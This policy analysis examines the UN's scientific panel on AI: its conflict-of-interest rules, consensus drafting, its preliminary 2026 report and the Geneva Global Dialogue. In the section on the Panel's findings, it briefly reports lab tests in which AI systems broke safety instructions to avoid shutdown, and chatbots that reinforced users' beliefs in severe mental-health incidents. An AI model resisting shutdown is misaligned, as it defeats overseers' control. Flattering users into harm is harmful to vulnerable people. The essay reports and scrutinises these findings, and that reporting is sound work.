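A panel without industry scientists would lack first-hand knowledge of how developers build AI models, since private companies produced 91% of notable models in 2025, according to the figure Ressa gave reporters. The four members at US firms also make up only a tenth of the Panel. Disclosure still matters, because in a group that works by consensus, a few determined members can soften a sentence without winning a vote.

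The drafters tightened the disclosure rule in one respect and loosened it in another. In the United Nations draft of 4 June 2025, they encouraged candidates to disclose "actual, potential and perceived" conflicts of interest, but did not require it. In the United Nations draft of 24 June, they made disclosure compulsory and extended it to members' time in office, but removed those three adjectives. If a member's employer sells a product that the Panel is assessing, that should count as a conflict under either version, but the later wording leaves more room for argument about whether members must disclose a conflict that only outsiders perceive.

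Neither version required publication. When the EU's delegate asked in June how the Panel manages conflicts, Ressa listed ongoing disclosure, confidentiality arrangements and strict limits on access to meetings and documents. She said members were very transparent about concerns "among the panel", but that does not help people outside the Panel. She did not mention recusal, under which members would sit out discussions of their own employers.

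Tucker and colleagues compare this with practice elsewhere. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database, the World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and reports, and the IPCC keeps declarations confidential but has a standing committee review them. Tucker and colleagues recommend the most open of these models, plus a standing committee and recusal rules. This seems right for a panel whose members assess their own employers' products, and publishing the declarations would cost very little.

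Tucker and colleagues also criticise the Panel's evidence, which relies heavily on results from developers or groups close to them, even though the Panel warns that developers conduct many of the safety assessments of their own systems. One example in the critique, the estimate of how fast AI agents are improving, is weaker than the rest because it comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

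They also suspect that the report's focus on the most advanced AI reflects the interests of prominent members. The Panel's choice of sources gives this some support. Ressa told the Assembly that the Panel had relied on the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Ravindran and colleagues, 2026), and both Bengio and Balaraman Ravindran sit on the Panel. Experts often have good reasons to cite their own work, but readers need to know how the Panel chose its priorities to judge whether that was true here.

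### Independence from the UN, and the missing rules

According to Oweke, governments wanted the UN to provide only administrative and logistical help, partly because UN agencies compete for mandates and donations in this field. They also did not want to give the secretariat to the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which coordinates it today.

Three people from the United Nations University helped edit and draft the first report, and nine staff from other UN bodies served as rapporteurs. The drafting helpers answered to the Panel on content and to the university only on administrative matters. The report contains no similar assurance about the rapporteurs, although some of them work for agencies with their own AI programmes. Their involvement makes the sentence about a "promising" UN-based platform look less disinterested than it may have been, though it does not show that anyone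 influenced the text.

Clear procedures would help to settle such questions, but governments could not agree on any and adopted a vague resolution instead. In the IPCC and IPBES, the plenary decides the rules on conflicts of interest, drafting and decision-making, and a smaller bureau administers them. The Panel's Co-Chairs and Vice-Chairs, at most five people, have to both decide and administer its rules. This protects the rules from governments, but it also lets the people who apply them rewrite them. In June the UK's delegate asked whether the Panel would publish its methodology and how members and non-members had shared the drafting. Ressa replied only that drafting was collective.

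### Consensus, dissent and the "floor of our concern"

At their meeting in Madrid in April 2026, Panel members discussed what to do if one member's strong objection to a conclusion held up the whole report. They agreed that each member would review the full text at the end and decide whether to sign off. Anyone who refused could have their disagreement stated at the end of the report, but could not stop publication. Bengio told the Assembly that nobody had used this option, because members had negotiated until they agreed. Ressa added that during drafting any member could challenge the wording, add evidence or record that they could not support a sentence.

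She said that such dissent "stays visible", but readers of the published report cannot see it. The disclaimer describes a "broad consensus" and says that "no member is expected to endorse every single point", but it does not identify any point on which members disagreed. Bengio spoke of including points on which "a sufficient majority" agreed, but gave no number. Tucker and colleagues want the Panel to publish its threshold and set out competing scientific views side by side, which would be more useful than a general disclaimer.

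Ressa argued that the need for consensus had made the report cautious. She told the Assembly that when 40 scientists have to agree, "you build toward the center", so governments were getting "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". In July she called the report "the minimum we all agree on".

However, the centre of the members' opinions can be stronger than the floor, which is the strongest claim they would all accept. Suppose ten members think a harm is slight, twenty think it moderate and ten think it severe. If all 40 had to accept the text, it would describe the harm as at least slight. If they built towards the centre, they would call it moderate, which ten of them would consider too strong. The disclaimer and Bengio's account fit building towards the centre better, because members could let through sentences they did not fully support.

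Negotiation can also remove hopeful claims. Ressa said that members had debated the balance between risks and opportunities, and that those from developing countries had pressed for the opportunities. Members would have found it as hard to agree on a promising use of AI as on a danger if the evidence for either was thin.

If the report omits a risk, that therefore doesn't mean the risk is small, since members may have failed to agree on it or run out of time. Nor are the dangers it does include necessarily all worse than the text suggests. When a decision depends on a finding, the studies cited beside it are a better guide to its strength than the fact that 40 people approved the whole report.

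## The first report, the Geneva meeting and the preparations for 2027

The General Assembly appointed the Panel's 40 members on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to two, according to the Associated Press. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The US delegate argued that the UN was overreaching. Annalena Baerbock, then President of the General Assembly, seemed to reply to this in Geneva that July. According to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, she told anyone who doubted the UN's mandate to look in its Charter.

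### Five months of drafting

The members divided the work among seven groups, which covered the science of AI; its uses in health, education, farming and research; the economy; security and the environment; human rights, information and democracy; culture, personal autonomy and child safety; and the management and governance of AI. Panel Co-Chair Yoshua Bengio told the Assembly in June that members ranked the groups they wanted to join, and that anyone could read another group's drafts or sit in on its meetings, according to the United Nations transcript. He said a volunteer in each group kept it on schedule but had no extra say over the text.

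When the members met in Madrid in April, they had less than three months left. They agreed on the report's structure and set up a small editorial group, with at least one volunteer from each working group, to make urgent drafting decisions. Most members then had two or three meetings a week. Maria Ressa, the other Panel Co-Chair, said they had "roughly a month to argue this all out".

Bengio told the Assembly that a report written this quickly could not be comprehensive, so the Panel called it preliminary. In its press release of 1 July, the United Nations (2026) promised the first comprehensive report for 2027.

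### What the Panel found

The central warning of the *Preliminary Report* is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's page for the report. In the executive summary, the Panel supports this warning with a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. The Panel also reports that nobody has a reliable method for keeping control of highly autonomous systems, and that in laboratory tests some systems have broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

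The Panel also found that sexual abuse material made with AI is circulating more often, and that it harms women and children most. Chatbots that reinforce users' existing beliefs have been a factor in several severe mental health incidents, including deaths. Meanwhile, more than three million researchers use AI predictions of protein structures, and radiologists have used AI to detect breast cancer earlier. More than a billion people talk to AI systems every week, but adoption is far lower in developing countries.

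### Two days in Geneva

Attendance counts for 6 and 7 July vary. Estonia's ambassador, Rein Tammsaar, who co-chaired the Dialogue with Egriselda López of El Salvador, welcomed "nearly 4,000" people. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, cited more than 4,000 registrations and over 170 countries. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, gives more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives the lowest figures, with more than 3,000 participants, 163 countries and over 60 ministers. The higher numbers probably include people who registered but did not attend. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page also gives 163 countries, which is the safest figure to use and means that about 30 of the UN's 193 members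 sent nobody.

The Panel presented its report on the first morning, straight after the opening speeches, and delegates found a copy on their chairs. Bengio summarised the main risks and repeated that making policy was the delegates' job. He then said that, in his own opinion, the current path is "seriously dangerous" and governments need to wake up.

Ressa picked out three cases. In Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation had turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and "antibiotics" into "insecticides". An AI model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. A 14-year-old boy had died in 2024 after months of conversation with a chatbot that never suggested he call for help.

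### Did the findings get any further?

The organisers planned the meeting before the report existed, so they did not build it around the report. By early May the Dialogue Co-Chairs were describing reactions to their first draft of the themes and structure, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation. Governments and organisations that wanted to speak had until 28 May to apply, more than a month before the report came out. In June El Salvador's delegate said she and her colleagues were looking for ways to bring the Panel's expertise into thematic discussions they had already designed.

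South Korea's delegate had asked the Panel to share the report before the Dialogue, and Pakistan's had asked for early information about its scope. The Panel published the report on a Wednesday and presented it the following Monday, which left two full working days in between. The Panel's web page has the executive summary in all six official UN languages but the full report only in English and French, so a ministry that works in Arabic or Spanish had only the summary to prepare from in its own language.

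The Dialogue Co-Chairs released their summary on 8 September. It is 18 pages long, according to *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), a commentary from New York University's Center on International Cooperation. In the summary, the Co-Chairs name four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network sets out on its *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page. The table compares four of the Panel's points with those areas and with earlier texts on the same subjects.

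| The Panel's point | In the four areas of convergence | Already in circulation |
|---|---|---|
| AI harms children, including through sexual abuse material | Protecting children from AI-related harms "throughout the AI life cycle" | UN guidance on children's rights online (2021); a G7 statement (June 2026) |
| Access to AI tools alone does not bring equal benefit | Countries must build capacity, "not access alone" | Capacity-building is a subject area in resolution 79/325 |
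| AI tools fail speakers of many languages | One word, "linguistic", in a list of implications | The same word is in paragraph 4 of the resolution |
| Safeguards cannot keep pace with capabilities | Only a general call to weigh opportunities against risks | Bengio's earlier safety reports, among others |

The Center on International Cooperation singles out the protection of children as a theme that stood out in the summary. The Panel may have contributed to this, but others were already calling for such protection before the Panel's presentation. Child-rights groups had pressed for it before the meeting, and CRIN's *The inaugural Global Dialogue on AI Governance must deliver for children*, a joint statement from campaigners, lists several UN texts that already put children's rights at the centre of AI governance. France's delegate told the Assembly in June that the G7 had just adopted a statement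 on protecting children online. On the morning of the presentation, before the Panel's Co-Chairs had spoken, Secretary-General António Guterres called for an AI Child Safety Pledge, under which companies would test any system a child can reach, stop their AI from producing sexual images of children, and connect a child in distress to a human being.

A match between the report and the summary is evidence of influence only if it would have been unlikely without the report. The Dialogue Co-Chairs would almost certainly have mentioned children anyway. The phrase about capacity and access is a closer match because the Panel made the same contrast, but developing countries have wanted more than access for years. Stronger evidence would be a passage that credits the Panel, a figure only the Panel had published, or a delegation that changed its position between June and July.

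Two later remarks drew on the speeches presenting the report, but neither shows that anyone had used the report itself. At a press event on 6 July, Baerbock repeated Bengio's remark that intelligence brings power and credited him, according to the United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The next day Rebecca Finlay, who was co-chairing a session, recalled Ressa's real-world examples, according to a United Nations transcript.

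The warning about safeguards is missing from the four areas of convergence. Guterres had taken it up on the first morning, when he asked for common baselines for the most advanced systems and common methods of verifying their risks. In June, El Salvador's delegate had also named safe and reliable AI as one of the subjects for the thematic discussions. Delegations may still have discussed the warning, since the list contains only what they broadly share. The Dialogue Co-Chairs also wrote that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance".

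Governments' own statements suggest the same. According to an attendee's notes in the G20 Interfaith Forum's *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 2*, Katy Strickland, speaking for the United States, talked about adoption, infrastructure and treating industry as a full partner, and argued that companies often understand AI's development better than governments do. Neither finding appears in those notes, which are only highlights. The Panel had started from much the same fact, that developers have the expertise, but concluded that the world needs independent assessment.

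EJIL: Talk! reports that the EU's statement called for human-centred AI grounded in human rights law. The EU had held that position long before July and had already asked for a brief on children. The joint statement of the G77 and China does not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. In June, both the bloc's speaker and China's own delegate had focused on access, finance and the gap between rich and poor countries. The report does not appear to have changed any of these positions, which is unsurprising after two working days.

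### A yearly report on a technology that changes monthly

The Panel's members describe an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers need evidence before they act, but by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late. Bengio told the Assembly that this happens because studies take months or years to carry out and publish, and companies release products without waiting for them.

The UN calendar adds further delay. If a new kind of AI agent released in August 2026 made payroll fraud much easier, and researchers took eight months to document it, they would publish in April 2027, probably too late for the report due in May. The finding would have to wait for the 2028 report, and by then governments would have finished reviewing the Global Digital Compact. AI systems would also have changed between reports. If the length of tasks that leading systems can handle kept doubling every four to seven months,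 it would be roughly three to six times as long in May 2027 as in July 2026.

By late September, weeks after the first report, leading researchers and technology executives were publicly warning about increasingly capable AI systems and arguing over whether to slow their development, according to the Center on International Cooperation. A government that wanted the Panel's assessment of the evidence in that debate would have to wait about seven months for the next annual report.

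The Panel is responding to this with thematic briefs. In June, Ressa told the Assembly that members had discussed briefs on the environment, on child safety and on how well existing governance instruments work, and perhaps others on space, quantum technology, courts and financial markets. By mid-November the Panel had started publishing them, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026).

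With briefs, the Panel can publish findings before the next annual report, but it must still wait for researchers to finish their studies, because it synthesises research and does not run its own. The topics Ressa listed are broad subjects that members could plan for in advance. The EU had asked for a brief on "recent developments in AI", which would be more useful to a government facing a sudden change. The Panel is required to present only its annual report at the Dialogue, so a brief published in December would be discussed in May only if someone decided to raise it.

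### The second Dialogue

On 16 October 2026 the President of the General Assembly appointed Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea as the new Dialogue Co-Chairs. They will chair the meeting in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which already coordinates the Panel's secretariat, is taking over the Dialogue's secretariat from ITU and UNESCO, Gill said in Geneva. Having one office serve both bodies should make it easier to time the Panel's report for the meeting, but it also gives more influence to an office that governments had been wary of.

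Williams and Cha have a harder job than their predecessors, López and Tammsaar, who could write a summary on their own authority. Williams and Cha must also consult governments on common understandings for the September 2027 review. They had about six and a half months between their appointment and the meeting. If the Panel again publishes a few days before the meeting, governments will do most of their bargaining with only the preliminary report and any briefs published by then.

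The Center on International Cooperation wants the new Dialogue Co-Chairs to use the Panel's work as a "scientific compass" for the consultations and the structure of the meeting. In January 2026, *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, by two of its researchers (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026), had also proposed an evaluation framework that the Dialogue would develop with the Panel. The framework could be the more useful idea if it produced a regular check on what had happened since the last meeting, because the resolution does not require one.

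Using the Panel's findings to guide the Dialogue is easier to arrange, and this time the organisers have a report to work from. Williams and Cha choose the main topics, so they could take some of them from the findings. They could open each round of consultations with a short briefing from the relevant working group, and ask the Panel to publish its next report in March. The Panel could refuse, but South Korea is well placed to ask because it wanted the first report early. Williams and Cha could also use their own summary to note which findings governments had taken up, disputed or ignored, and they need no new powers for any of these steps.

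### What could get in the way

Any ambitious agreement would need at least tacit acceptance from the United States and China. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) argues that the two countries are moving further apart. The United States voted against appointing the Panel but still sent a speaker to Geneva, which suggests that it objects more to UN authority over AI than to discussing AI. It could accept common understandings on adoption and skills, but common safety baselines for the most advanced systems would mainly affect American and Chinese companies, which develop almost all of those systems.

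China is warmer towards the UN. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, said that China would work through the UN on major questions of AI governance, guided by openness, open-source cooperation and shared benefits, according to China Daily (2026). But in July 2025 China also proposed its own World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as the likely headquarters. Ten days after the Geneva meeting closed, the state-run magazine Beijing Review published the *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World AI Conference* (2026), which gave the results of a separate Chinese-hosted meeting on global AI governance. A second institution need not damage the UN's, but it could divert money and attention from the UN's work on capacity-building, the subject on which the Dialogue has the best chance of agreement.

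EJIL: Talk! reaches a similar view of where agreement is possible. Its contributors read the statements from Geneva and found one recurring theme that could lead to commitments, which was access to AI technology together with the ability to govern it. They doubt that human rights could do the same. Japan, Türkiye, and the G77 and China left human rights out of their statements, while the EU, Australia and Uruguay included them.

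That does not fit easily with the Dialogue Co-Chairs' summary, which lists respect for human rights as an area of convergence. But leaving a subject out of a short speech does not mean opposing it, and Uruguay belongs to the G77, so the bloc's silence does not reflect every member's position. Agreeing on the wording will be difficult. In June the Arab Group's speaker supported AI frameworks that respect human rights "while taking into consideration cultural specificities" and national values, and the EU would probably resist that qualification. López and Tammsaar could describe a general sympathy for human rights without settling that dispute. Williams and Cha need language that both sides will accept, and they may find it only on protecting children.
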